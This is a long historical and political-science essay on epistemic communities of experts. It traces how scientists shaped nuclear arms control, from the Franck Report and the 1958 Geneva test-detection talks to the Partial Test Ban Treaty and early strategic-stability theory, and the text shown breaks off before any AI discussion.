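# Epistemic communities of scientists and technical experts in dialogue on nuclear and AI risks

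## What an epistemic community is and how it could influence governments

An epistemic community is a network of recognised experts who agree on what causes a problem, how to test claims about it and what governments should do about it. Physicists, seismologists and military strategists have formed such networks around nuclear weapons since 1945. In the past decade, AI researchers have begun to hold similar international dialogues. Political scientists use the concept to study whether experts change what governments do or only supply arguments for decisions governments would have made anyway.

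Officials regularly have to make decisions that depend on technical questions they cannot judge themselves. A president considering a ban on nuclear tests, for example, needs to know whether instruments can tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, and few presidents can interpret seismic data. A rival would have reasons to hide a test on its territory, and reassurance from its scientists is unconvincing if they answer to the government under suspicion. When officials on both sides lack technical knowledge and distrust the other side's facts, an agreement depends on facts that both sides accept and on people whom each government trusts to vouch for them.

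### The definition and its four parts

The standard definition comes from the political scientist Peter Haas's *Introduction* (1992) to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. Haas defined an epistemic community as "a network of professionals with recognized expertise and competence in a particular domain" whose claim to policy-relevant knowledge carries authority. The members may come from several disciplines, but they have four things in common.

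- They share values, which give them a reason to act. In the nuclear case, one such value was the conviction that two enemies should work together to avoid a nuclear war, whatever else divided them.
- They share causal beliefs, which connect possible policies with results. An example is the belief that a shield against missiles would lead the other side to build more missiles.
- They share notions of validity, meaning their own standards for weighing evidence. Seismologists from rival countries may dispute a reading, but they accept the same kinds of measurement as relevant to the dispute.
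- They share a policy enterprise, a practical project to which they apply their skills in the belief that people will be better off for it. A ban on nuclear tests that each side could check was one.

Standards of validity were much weaker in nuclear strategy than in seismology. No two nuclear powers had fought a nuclear war, so strategists relied on scenarios and models rather than data. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, notes that the arms control experts based their policy goals on a theory that nobody could test, and that policy makers treated as proven anyway. In Haas's account, an epistemic community can be influential even when it is wrong, because he studies the political influence of knowledge on which experts agree without assuming that it is true.

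Few scholars apply the definition strictly. Dunlop (2011), in *Epistemic Communities*, counted 638 works in 54 disciplines that cited Haas's article, and found that they seldom identified a community by its four shared beliefs. More often they used the term for any group of experts who advise on policy. This loose usage makes the influence of epistemic communities look more common than it is, since almost every government decision involves some expert.

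### From uncertainty to institutions

Haas explains the influence of experts by a chain with three links: uncertainty, interpretation and institutionalisation.

Uncertainty leads governments to seek expert advice. It is greatest when a state's success depends on what other states choose, and when an action has many consequences that nobody can fully estimate. Haas's examples include strategies for averting nuclear destruction. Decision makers can at best list the possible outcomes, without assigning probabilities to them. They also cannot rely on their usual political judgment, because leaders who do not know what a policy will do cannot tell which allies it will win or whether it will help them stay in office. But leaders do not always notice how little they understand, and they often ask for help only after a crisis. Experts sometimes provoke one by publishing a finding that alarms the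 public.

Experts give officials an interpretation of how some process works and what would probably follow from interfering with it. Haas does not mean raw data, which would not help an official much, or guesses about the enemy's intentions. Experts may tell a government outright where its interest lies, or they may describe the problem in a way that lets officials work out the interest for themselves. For example, a government that regards missile defence purely as protection has an interest in building as much as it can afford. If its advisers persuade it that its rival will respond with more missiles, its interest changes even though the military situation has not. Experts also influence governments by declaring options unworkable, which leaves politicians fewer to choose from.

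Institutionalisation makes the influence last. Members take posts in ministries, advisory bodies and the secretariats of international organisations, where their way of seeing the problem becomes routine. Officials in one state may then persuade officials in another. Through this diffusion, a community that begins inside one country can have international effects. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, made this argument about American experts on nuclear arms control.

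Haas also suggests that cooperation established in this way can persist after the distribution of power that once supported it has changed. This is his boldest claim, because it treats knowledge as a cause in its own right, alongside power. But he concedes that the power of states still strongly affects how far they follow expert advice. In the same special issue, John Ikenberry studied the British and American economists who helped to shape the Bretton Woods agreement of 1944 on the postwar economy. Haas concludes from this study that experts could agree only in areas removed from political conflict. Nuclear weapons are not such an area. Ronald Krebs, a critic whom Cross quotes, similarly argues that experts may dominate on technical questions, including the details of how to use military force, but that leaders seldom learn about the basic issues from them. If he is right, scientists probably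 influenced how governments verified nuclear agreements more than whether governments wanted them.

### Professions, interest groups and advocacy networks

A profession is broader than an epistemic community because its members share training and methods but need not want the same policy. Haas gives the example of economists, who are a profession, and Keynesian economists, who may form an epistemic community. Similarly, some physicists designed nuclear weapons, others campaigned to abolish them, and a few did both at different times.

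Members of an interest group share an aim but not a theory of cause and effect. Haas distinguishes them from an epistemic community by how each would respond to new evidence. If findings undermined the causal beliefs of an epistemic community, its members would withdraw from the policy debate, whereas an interest group would carry on. In the dispute over whaling, he classes the biologists who studied whales as an epistemic community and the managers of the whaling industry as an interest group. The test is demanding, and Dunlop doubts that any group can have political influence while staying so detached from politics. In practice, experts look for allies and strike bargains, sometimes with interest groups.

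Advocacy networks start from moral conviction. Cross mentions campaigners for a free Tibet, who may take advice from an epistemic community of human rights lawyers without belonging to it. A movement against nuclear weapons can recruit eminent physicists and remain an advocacy network, as long as it opposes the weapons because they are morally wrong and would do so whatever the physicists found. One person can belong to both kinds of group, and many nuclear scientists did.

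### Where experts meet, and what they want

Diplomats classify international talks by who takes part. In Track 1 talks, officials speak for their governments and can commit them. Track 2 talks involve only private experts, who cannot commit a government but can try out ideas that no official could yet raise. Track 1.5 talks mix officials with private experts. The Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War starting in 1957, were Track 2 meetings. These labels are a poor guide to participants' connections. A physicist who advises a president can attend a Track 2 meeting on Saturday and brief the White House on Monday. Such connections may matter more than the label, because an idea from a Track 2 meeting reaches a government only if someone takes it to officials who will listen.

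Experts in the same dialogue may also have different goals. Some may seek disarmament, which means reducing weapons with the aim of eliminating them. Others may seek arms control, which consists of agreed limits on weapons or their use that make war less likely, and which can leave large arsenals in place. Many supporters of arms control aim for strategic stability, a condition in which neither nuclear power gains by striking first or by racing to build more weapons. For example, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited systems meant to shoot down incoming missiles but did not itself limit the missiles. A supporter of disarmament could fairly object that such a treaty does not reduce the danger, while a supporter of arms control would see its purpose as removing a reason to build more missiles.

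Two groups of physicists may therefore agree on every fact about radars and interceptors and still form separate epistemic communities, because their policy enterprises differ. Both need verification, the measurements and inspections that parties use to check compliance with an agreement, and they can often work together on it.

### Cohesion, and the power to choose experts

Haas left open why some communities persuade governments and others fail. Cross proposes that the difference depends largely on internal cohesion: the more cohesive an epistemic community is, the more likely it is to influence policy. She measures cohesion by four things, each a matter of degree: how members were selected and trained, the frequency and quality of their meetings, which professional norms they share, and how far they have a common culture. Informal meetings in small groups matter a good deal, because people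 who know each other well can disagree on substance and still reach a common position.

Cross also extends the concept beyond natural scientists. Haas never limited it to them, but most later studies did. She argues that professionalism holds a community together, so diplomats, judges and military officers can form one too. Her evidence comes largely from the European Union, where she reports that senior officers sometimes receive instructions from their capitals that would break a consensus among their colleagues. They then stay away and send a deputy to read out the instructions, to avoid opposing the consensus in person.

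Those officers serve allied states and have similar training. Experts from hostile states usually begin with much less in common, so by Cross's measures a community that spans two rival powers would start out weak, unless its members shared training in a discipline such as physics. Her thesis is a hypothesis, and the best-known nuclear case fits it awkwardly. Adler describes the American arms control community as several factions that found common ground against their intellectual and political rivals, yet he credits it with a key role. Perhaps a shared opponent can partly substitute for cohesion. Cross's measures still offer a way to judge a group's strength before looking at its results, so that a group isn't called cohesive simply because it succeeded.

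A more serious objection is that leaders can choose their experts. Haas himself observes that a leader may consult experts to justify a policy he already wants, to put off a decision, or to have somebody to blame later. Dunlop calls a community "governmental" when decision makers have picked its members to support a course already set. One of her examples is the Delors Committee, which worked out how to achieve a European monetary union that political leaders already wanted. In the nuclear field, too, the United States government initially selected the arms control experts whom Adler studied, as Cross notes.

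Cross replies that a group's origin matters little, because a committee can start to act independently of whoever set it up. Haas agrees that experts called in for political reasons sometimes push policy towards goals their patrons never had in mind. This can surely happen, but a leader who hears several rival groups may still simply adopt the one whose conclusions suit him, so that the advice matches the decision without having influenced it. Dunlop found something like this in the dispute over growth hormones in cattle, where American and European experts read the same evidence differently and each reading served to justify a different policy. She also cites a survey of nuclear scientists in the United States and the European Union, whose policy preferences varied with their politics and their country. Choosing scientists by politics or nationality therefore partly determines the advice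 they will give.

Dunlop addresses this problem by separating means from ends. Experts may control knowledge about the means while politicians keep control of the ends, and the balance can shift over time. A president might decide alone that he wants a test ban but depend entirely on seismologists for its terms. The seismologists would have real influence in that case, but saying that scientists brought about the treaty would overstate it.

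### Four questions for testing a claim of influence

According to Haas, researchers who want to show that experts influenced a decision should identify the community's members and their beliefs, trace what the members did and whom they reached, and consider other explanations for the decision.

Critics of the concept of epistemic communities complain that scholars too often assume the experts had access to officials. A convincing account names the official who heard the idea and shows that this person had a say in the decision. Access alone is weak evidence of influence, since officials can listen to experts and do nothing.

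A treaty is much better evidence of experts' influence if it contains something unusual that they had proposed, such as a particular limit or method of inspection. Many people wanted to avoid nuclear war, so the fact that a treaty serves this aim doesn't show that any one group influenced it.

To show that a community influenced a government, a study must establish that the experts proposed the idea before officials adopted it, and that the officials did not reach it by another route. Haas recommends studying the years before the community became active, which helps to establish this. The study should also continue past the date of the decision because, as Dunlop points out, governments can learn slowly and an idea may shape policy long after the experts who proposed it have left.

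*Would the government have made the same decision without them?* This is the hardest of the four questions to answer. An election, a military setback, a frightening crisis or the cost of a weapon may have been enough to bring about the decision. Haas suggests comparing countries where a community was active with countries where it was not, but the nuclear rivalry involved only two superpowers and a small number of treaties, so there are few cases to compare. The answer will usually be a judgement of likelihood, but the question is still worth asking because a claim of influence can pass the other three tests and fail this one.

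Participants' memoirs are weak evidence on most of these points, and weakest on the last. Participants write knowing how events turned out, and they understandably want to have mattered. A scientist who remembers talking to a minister may never have learned of the intelligence report or budget figures that reached the same minister that week. Private meetings often leave no public minutes to check a memoir against, and two memoirs by friends who attended the same meeting are not independent evidence. Officials' recollections have faults too, since a politician may credit scientists to make a decision look respectable, or leave them out to keep the credit. Haas lists biographical accounts and interviews among his sources, together with early publications and testimony to legislatures, but as evidence of what a community's members believed. A dated memorandum in the files of the official who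 made a decision is better evidence of influence on that decision than a memoir.

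## The atomic scientists and the dispute over detecting nuclear tests, 1945–1963

The scientists who built the atomic bomb were among the first experts to propose international control of it. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) sent *The Franck Report*, formally the *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems*, to the American Secretary of War weeks before the first nuclear test. They worked at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme. They argued that the United States could keep the bomb to itself for a few years at most, because scientists in other countries already knew the underlying facts, and that without effective international control a nuclear arms race would begin as soon as the bomb became public. They were right that the American monopoly would be short, since the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. But they had no visible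 effect on the decision to use the bomb against Japan. According to *The Franck Report* (2017) by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, a government committee had concluded ten days before the scientists' report that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning.

After the war, scientists' associations at several laboratories joined to form the Federation of American Scientists, which lobbied Congress for civilian control of atomic energy. Eugene Rabinowitch, the main writer of the Franck Report, co-founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a journal on the dangers of nuclear weapons. The movement combined technical claims with moral conviction, so it was partly an advocacy network. Its members gained a more direct role in policy when the government hired them as advisers.

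In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, which took on five consultants. Their work, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after Acheson and the consultants' chairman, David Lilienthal. As they explained in the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the consultants started from an existing American commitment to seek international control. They worked out the means over seven weeks of visits to bomb plants and talks with physicists, engineers and geologists.

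The technical advice led the consultants away from simple inspection. A country that makes fuel for power stations goes through most of the steps needed for a bomb, so inspecting nationally owned plants would have been almost hopeless. The consultants therefore proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants, leaving only safer work to national governments. Some of that work relied on denaturing, which means mixing nuclear fuel with a material that makes it hard to use in a bomb. When readers questioned how safe this was, the State Department had a group of leading Manhattan Project scientists review it. They concluded that denaturing could help a system of control but could not provide safety by itself.

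Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations in June 1946, kept the international authority but added penalties for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls worked. The Soviet Union replied that governments should ban and destroy the weapons before arranging controls. It was building its own bomb, and the Baruch Plan would have required it to open its territory to an authority in which it expected to be outvoted, while the only nuclear power gave up nothing at first. Baruch's stand on the veto made a Soviet refusal easier to justify. The original scheme would probably have failed too, because it also asked the Soviet Union to stop before the United States disarmed, and knowing where the uranium was could not settle which government should take the first risk.

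### Two groups of advisers

The same quarrel over whether a ban or its controls should come first blocked disarmament talks for another decade. *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (Barth, 1998) describes how both governments looked for a smaller first step and in 1957 took up a ban on nuclear tests. Public fear of fallout gave them a reason. In 1954 a 15-megaton American test (equal to 15 million tons of TNT) had contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of the men on board.

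American physicists disagreed about a test ban. Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence of the Livermore weapons laboratory opposed one, and spoke of a hydrogen bomb that would be 95 per cent free of fallout. Such a bomb would have weakened the main public objection to testing. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, President Eisenhower established the President's Science Advisory Committee under James Killian. Its members included Hans Bethe and other physicists who disagreed with Teller.

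According to Richards and Zavales (1996) in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, a panel under Bethe reported in April 1958 that 24 stations in the Soviet Union, together with mobile inspection teams, could detect underground explosions down to one or two kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT). The panel also judged that a ban would carry little risk for the United States and that further testing by both sides would erode the American lead. It made these political and military judgements without any diplomats or political scientists among its members. Teller complained that the panel had ignored deliberate cheating.

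Teller opposed a test ban partly because of detection, but in the recorded interview *A ban on testing* he also objected to giving up knowledge that careful testing could provide. A perfect detection system would probably not have won him over.

Eisenhower proposed that experts from both sides work out a monitoring system before the diplomats negotiated. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, at first objected that technical experts could not solve a political problem, but agreed in May 1958.

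### Why a small explosion resembles an earthquake

An explosion deep enough underground traps its radioactive debris, so distant observers can detect it only by the shaking of the ground. The fastest seismic wave is the P-wave, a pulse of compression that travels through the earth much as sound does through air. Seismographs record the ground's movement as the wave passes, and seismologists can estimate where the wave began by comparing its arrival times at several stations.

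Working out what caused the wave is harder. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so the ground should first move upward at every station. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, pushing the ground in some directions and pulling it in others, so the first movement should be downward at some stations. This test, called first motion, was the only one that Western experts accepted in 1958. A clear downward movement shows that the event was an earthquake, but upward movement at every station doesn't prove an explosion, because all the stations may lie in directions in which an earthquake pushed.

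The test also fails when the signal is weak. The ground always moves slightly, and this background noise hides the start of a small P-wave, so nobody can tell whether the ground moved up or down first. A network can therefore detect an event without identifying it. *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* reported that the American monitoring system of the time could detect underground explosions of ten kilotons or more with near certainty but could not identify any of them as nuclear.

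The experts of 1958 had only one contained underground nuclear explosion to learn from, the American Rainier test of September 1957, with a yield of 1.7 kilotons. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, announced that no station more than 250 miles (400 kilometres) away had detected Rainier. After scientists protested, it corrected the distance to 3,700 kilometres, based on a seismic record from Alaska. But that record shows many signals of similar size within the same 24 hours, and about ten earthquakes a day around the world produce waves comparable to Rainier's.

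### The Conference of Experts

Delegations from eight countries met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. James Fisk, who was neutral on a test ban, led the American delegation. Its members included Lawrence and Robert Bacher, who moderately supported one. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told the Americans to treat their work as purely technical and said he did not expect them to need political guidance. The Soviet delegation, led by the geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov, included a senior diplomat.

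The experts agreed to rely on sound waves, radio signals and radioactive debris to detect explosions in the air and the oceans. *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* (Scoville, 1959), an account from inside the CIA, describes how evidence could change the Soviet position. When the Soviet scientists presented theoretical estimates of the distance at which sound waves could reveal a test, three Western scientists spent the night analysing more than 200 real observations and found that the ranges were much shorter. The Soviet delegation accepted the Western conclusions almost unchanged. It resisted the use of aircraft to collect debris for weeks, evidently because it feared spying, but then accepted flights by a country's own aircraft with foreign observers on board.

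The need to identify underground tests determined the size of the detection network. Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, describe three designs, which differed mainly in the smallest explosion the network had to identify reliably.

| Design | Control posts | Estimated ability to identify underground events |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet proposal | 100–110 | 5% of explosions at 1 kiloton, 50% at 5 kilotons, 90% at 20 kilotons (a Western estimate) |
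| American calculation by Harold Brown and Richard Latter | About 650 | 90% of explosions at 1 kiloton |
| Compromise presented by William Penney of Britain | 160–170 on land, plus about 10 ships | About 90% of earthquakes equivalent to 5 kilotons recognised as natural, but few at 1 kiloton |

The delegations recommended the compromise, which raised the threshold from one kiloton to five and so cut the number of posts by about three quarters. Each post would need about 30 specialists, and 15 to 20 posts would be on Soviet territory. Each year the network would still record between 20 and 100 earthquakes that nobody could distinguish from explosions of about five kilotons. An international body could send inspectors to such sites, but the experts did not settle whether every unidentified event would lead to an inspection or whether a government could veto one.

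Seismology could not show that five kilotons was the right threshold. Fisk repeatedly asked Washington whether the compromise carried an acceptable risk, but got no answer. He had suggested that the report describe all three systems and leave the choice to governments, but Fedorov would agree only to a report that listed one. The scientists therefore made a political choice that their governments had not made. The number of posts remained the basis of negotiations for the next three years.

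The experts' influence is unusually easy to trace. Several days before the conference closed, Fisk and Penney told Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, what it would conclude. On 22 August Eisenhower offered to negotiate a test ban "on the basis of the experts' report" and to stop testing for a year once talks began on 31 October, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. Opponents in the administration also had some influence. The Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission insisted that any longer halt depend on progress towards other arms control measures.

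Rabinowitch hoped that scientists from all countries could agree on a solution to an international problem once someone had put it in scientific terms. A second meeting of experts that autumn, on preventing surprise attack, produced no agreement, and by January the agreement from the first meeting was also in trouble.

### New data and the muffled explosion

In October 1958, before the diplomats met, the United States carried out the Hardtack II test series, which included several underground explosions. American seismologists concluded that explosions produced weaker signals than they had inferred from Rainier, so an explosion of a given size had to be distinguished from many more earthquakes. They also found first motion harder to read. They now estimated that the Geneva network could reliably identify underground events only if they were about 20 kilotons or larger, rather than five. In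 the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, Killian explains the findings to senior officials, and Fisk assures them that the new data are considerably more reliable than Rainier's.

Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that probably 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year were indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China. Richards and Zavales report that by the early 1970s seismologists put the figure for those two countries at about zero. Romney had assumed too many earthquakes and too insensitive a network. Richards and Zavales think the network proposed in 1958 would have performed far better than governments then thought necessary. But they had records of more than 1,500 later explosions, and an official in 1959 could hardly have known that the pessimists were wrong.

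A second difficulty came from theory. At Teller's suggestion, Albert Latter and others at RAND, a research organisation that worked for the Air Force, had studied how a country might hide an underground test. When a bomb is packed tightly in rock, the explosion crushes and permanently deforms the rock around it, which sends out a strong seismic wave. In a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls stays low enough for the rock to spring back, and the wave is much weaker. Latter calculated that a cavity could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300. If he was right, a 300-kiloton explosion, twenty times the size of the Hiroshima bomb, could look like a one-kiloton explosion.

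The factor of 300 reflected a difference in rock as well as the effect of the cavity. The calculation in *Use of Large Cavities to Reduce Seismic Waves from Underground Explosions* compares an explosion in a salt cavity with Rainier, which took place in tuff, a volcanic rock. A panel that Killian appointed under Lloyd Berkner thought a tenfold reduction more likely. In Project Cowboy, experimenters then fired conventional explosives in a salt dome, with eight charges in cavities and nine packed tightly for comparison. The results supported the principle that a cavity reduces seismic waves, but gave a factor below 300.

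Cowboy's results were also bad news for supporters of a ban. RAND's *Concealment of Underground Explosions* (1960) reports that muffling declined only gradually when a cavity was too small for its explosion. A country might therefore hide a 20-kiloton explosion from the Geneva network in a cavity no larger than some that already existed. Full muffling would require far more space. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) uses a radius of about 25 metres for a cavity in salt that would fully muffle one kiloton at a depth of one kilometre. Since the volume must grow in proportion to the yield, fully muffling 300 kilotons at that depth would require a radius of roughly 170 metres. Digging such a cavity in secret would be very difficult, but the experts could not prove that no country would try.

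### Experts divided by nationality

Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider the American data. In November 1959 they sent their scientists to a second technical meeting, and this time the two sides disagreed about almost everything. The Soviet experts rejected readings from the American Benioff seismograph because it did not meet the 1958 specification, and Fisk replied that no existing instrument met it.

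The Americans and Soviets also disagreed about which readings to count. The Soviet seismologist Yurii Riznichenko wanted to leave out stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the explosions. A layer deep in the earth does weaken the waves that arrive at roughly those distances, but Romney and his colleagues answered that he was discarding valid data to get the result he wanted. For the test called Blanca, the Americans calculated an average magnitude of 4.8 and the Soviets 5.1.

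Such small differences had large consequences. Each side fitted a formula to the data, in which *M* is the seismic magnitude and *Y* the yield in kilotons:

- United States: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*
- Soviet Union: *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

The logarithm of a one-kiloton yield is zero, so the American formula gives a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviet formula 4.2. Earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each drop of one magnitude, so the gap of 0.55 multiplies the number that could be mistaken for explosions by about three and a half. The Americans expected 25,000 earthquakes a year worldwide above the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion. The Soviets expected 7,400 and later cut their estimate to 3,000. Richards and Zavales cite a formula from later research on Nevada tests that gives a one-kiloton explosion a magnitude of 3.92, almost exactly midway between the American and Soviet magnitudes.

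Barth found from the transcripts that every scientist's position matched his nationality, even though the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether they wanted a ban. Robert Gilpin, an American political scientist writing in 1962, blamed the split on specious Soviet arguments. Barth is more cautious, and found no instruction to the Americans to stress disagreement and no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved what they said. The data were uncertain enough to allow several readings, and each delegation arrived at the one that suited its government. Haas's definition of an epistemic community requires that experts share standards for weighing evidence. These experts apparently shared such standards in 1958, when they argued over the range of sound waves, but not when the negotiations depended on the result.

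Bias alone does not explain Bethe's position. At the 1958 conference he had presented a paper meant to prove that nobody could muffle an underground explosion. In 1959 he defended the opposite conclusion alongside Latter, although he supported a test ban and Latter opposed one. Fedorov asked why Latter, who had written a book with Teller, had come at all. Richards and Zavales write that the Soviet scientists eventually accepted the theory but doubted that anyone could apply it in practice, while Barth writes that they dismissed it as speculation. The meeting ended without a joint conclusion.

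### From yearly inspections to a partial ban

In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban only underground tests that produced a seismic magnitude of 4.75 or more, which its experts equated with about 20 kilotons. It also proposed to inspect about 30 per cent of unidentified events, or about twenty a year in the Soviet Union. In March the Soviet government accepted the magnitude limit on condition that both sides also refrain from smaller tests for the time being, but it did not accept the inspection quota.

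Whether inspecting 30 per cent of events was enough to deter cheating depended on how much risk of a visit a country would accept. If inspectors chose events at random, a country that hid one test would have a 30 per cent chance of a visit, and one that hid five would have about an 83 per cent chance of at least one visit. A visit might still find nothing, because, as Scoville explained, inspectors would know the location only to within about five miles and might have to drill hundreds of feet for radioactive material. Scientists could estimate these chances, but they had no special authority on how much a secret test would be worth to Moscow, or how much risk the United States should accept in return for a ban.

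The President's science advisers influenced how the administration approached the detection of nuclear tests. Jacobson and Stein report a widespread belief that the advisers persuaded the administration to accept less than certain detection by arguing that a good chance of exposure would deter cheating. But Jacobson and Stein add that the idea suited Dulles, who already thought in terms of deterrence. The Soviet government treated inspections as an opportunity for espionage and maintained that the number of inspections was a political matter.

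In September 1961 the Soviet Union openly resumed testing, with about fifty explosions in three months. Scoville had predicted in 1959 that the Soviets would openly abandon a moratorium rather than risk being caught cheating. Bethe concluded that Soviet laboratories had probably worked at full speed throughout the pause, work that no seismograph could have detected. In January 1962 he said that a test ban was no longer a desirable goal.

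Better seismology then narrowed the technical gap. In August 1962 the United States offered to accept fewer inspections and a smaller monitoring network run by national staff under international supervision, but still insisted that some inspections be compulsory. After the Cuban missile crisis that October, Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year, and the United States eventually lowered its demand to seven. It is hard to see how seismologists could have settled the choice between three and seven, and by this stage each leader was probably considering what he could defend at home.

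The negotiators eventually reached agreement by leaving underground tests out of the ban. In April 1959, after the Hardtack findings, Eisenhower suggested a ban on tests in the lower atmosphere and the oceans, but Khrushchev refused. Brazil revived the idea of a partial ban in July 1962, and the following month Britain and the United States presented a draft that required no international controls. In July 1963 the two countries and the Soviet Union agreed in Moscow on the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

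The treaty's limits largely match those of the experts' 1958 agreement, which suggests that their dispute affected its terms. Richards and Zavales believe that doubts about seismology did much to prevent a complete ban. But the treaty also covered outer space, for which the experts had recommended no detection system, so governments could evidently tolerate uncertainty when they wanted an agreement.

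The leaders wanted a treaty in 1963 for reasons outside the experts' dispute. Barth credits the Cuban missile crisis with pushing both sides towards one, and public anger over fallout had been growing for years. A partial ban also restricted the weapons laboratories relatively little, since, as *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions* points out, the United States could continue its programme entirely underground. Teller and other opponents of a complete ban also had military objections, which would have remained even if seismographs had been perfect.

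The dispute led the Defense Department to increase government funding for seismology research more than thirtyfold in the early 1960s. By the end of the decade, seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963.

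## How American experts turned strategic stability into policy, 1957–1969

While seismologists argued over how to detect nuclear tests, other American experts studied which weapons and defences made a nuclear war more likely. They concluded that a country could endanger itself by defending its cities, and that it was safer if its enemy's missiles could survive an attack. In 1967 the US Secretary of Defense made part of this argument publicly. Adler's claim that experts made nuclear arms control possible depends on how these ideas got from research institutes into the government, and on whether they changed anything there.

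### How defending cities could make war more likely

Strategic stability is missing when each nuclear power would gain by striking first. Two governments could then go to war even if neither wanted to. The economist Thomas Schelling explained this danger in the late 1950s and called it the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. He compared it to an armed householder meeting an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

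Some invented numbers show how a defence could increase this fear. Suppose two countries have 1,000 warheads each. A surprise attack destroys 900 of the victim's warheads, and the victim fires back the remaining 100. Now suppose each country builds a defence that can stop 95 incoming warheads.

| | Warheads that land on a country if its rival strikes first | Warheads that land on it if it strikes first |
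|---|---|---|
| Without defences | 1,000 | 100 |
| With defences | 905 | 5 |

Striking first spares a country 900 warheads in both cases, but the defence matters because damage is not proportional to the number of warheads. A hundred hydrogen bombs would destroy the main cities of any country, so a leader who expected 100 in retaliation would gain almost nothing by attacking. If he expected only five, he might believe that his country could survive.

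Suppose a leader counts the damage from 100 or more warheads as a total loss, and the damage from five as a tenth of that. Without defences, striking first guarantees a total loss and waiting only risks one, so he should wait however nervous he is. With defences, striking first brings a tenth of a total loss. His expected loss from waiting is *p* times a total loss, where *p* is the probability that his rival is about to attack. Once he puts *p* above 10 per cent, striking first looks better. His rival can make the same calculation, and if the rival puts his bombers on alert as a precaution, *p* goes up.

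Defences could also drive an arms race. A country that wanted 100 warheads to get through its rival's defence would need 195 to survive an attack. If only a tenth of its warheads survived, it would have to own 1,950, and its rival would probably respond. It could instead hide missiles in submarines or bury them in concrete silos. If 500 of the original 1,000 survived an attack, 405 would get through the defence, and neither side would gain by striking first. The theory therefore favoured protecting missiles on both sides and leaving cities exposed.

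Most senior American officers found this reasoning odd, according to the historian Marc Trachtenberg, whom Adler quotes. They could see why the United States should protect its own bombers, but the same reasoning implied that it should perhaps not target Soviet missiles, or defend American cities even if defending them became feasible.

### The experts and their rivals

Adler describes the rise of strategic stability as a kind of evolution. Experts produce a variety of ideas and turn some into proposals. Political leaders play a large part by selecting among the proposals, and the selected ideas survive in institutions and spread to other countries.

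Disagreement over the atomic bomb dated from 1946, when two men at Yale University published opposite views of it. Bernard Brodie argued that the main purpose of armed forces would now be to avert wars. William Borden, a law student, expected countries to fight nuclear wars and to aim at each other's military bases. According to Wilson's *Strange Stability* (2025), Borden drew on criminology, reasoning that if fear of punishment did not stop pickpockets and murderers, it would hardly stop a dictator. The theory of stability assumed that Soviet leaders would hold back if they expected retaliation, so it could gain little support while officials agreed with Borden. Wilson finds that American commentators increasingly made that assumption by 1954, after Stalin's death.

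Some of the experts who developed the theory came from RAND, where economists and mathematicians studied war with quantitative methods. Albert Wohlstetter led studies there on how easily a surprise attack could destroy American bombers and, later, missiles. Others were physicists and engineers who had worked in wartime laboratories and now advised the President. Jerome Wiesner, an engineer at MIT, was staff director of the Gaither study of 1957, which examined how to defend the United States against nuclear attack. He later wrote that the study convinced him that no defence effort could prevent enormous loss of life in a major war if the Soviet Union tried to match it. He published this in 1965, before the main public dispute over missile defence, so hindsight about that dispute cannot have shaped it.

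These experts disagreed about a good deal, but they had common opponents. Supporters of complete disarmament thought the experts accepted too many weapons, while Borden's successors thought they gave up the chance to limit the damage of a war or to win it. Adler notes that the peace movement nevertheless sometimes helped the experts, and that scientists who favoured disarmament came to support arms control as a temporary measure.

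### From a failed conference to government posts

In November and December 1958, delegations from ten countries met in Geneva to discuss how to prevent surprise attacks. The Western experts wanted to study bombers, missiles and submarines and work out what inspectors would need to watch. The Soviet delegation wanted to discuss political measures, such as reducing foreign troops in Europe and keeping nuclear weapons out of Germany. The Norwegian strategist Johan Holst, whom Adler cites, found that the Western delegates often expected to persuade the other side by logical argument. They failed, and the conference ended without an agreement.

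The Surprise Attack Conference was more useful to the Americans as preparation than as diplomacy. It brought strategists and scientists together on a problem that inspection alone could not solve. Inspectors could count bombers on alert, but bombers ready to retaliate looked much like bombers ready to attack. A government could reduce the danger more reliably by choosing forces that did not need to take off at the first warning.

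The experts then began to publish, starting with a special issue of the journal *Daedalus* on arms control in autumn 1960. An enlarged version came out as a book early in 1961 and sold out its first printing of 20,000 copies, which Adler calls unprecedented for such a specialised work. Schelling and Morton Halperin published *Strategy and Arms Control* the same year. Members of the group also met regularly in a joint Harvard-MIT seminar. Cross treats such frequent meetings as a source of cohesion. The seminar also had unusually close ties to government, since several participants soon had jobs there.

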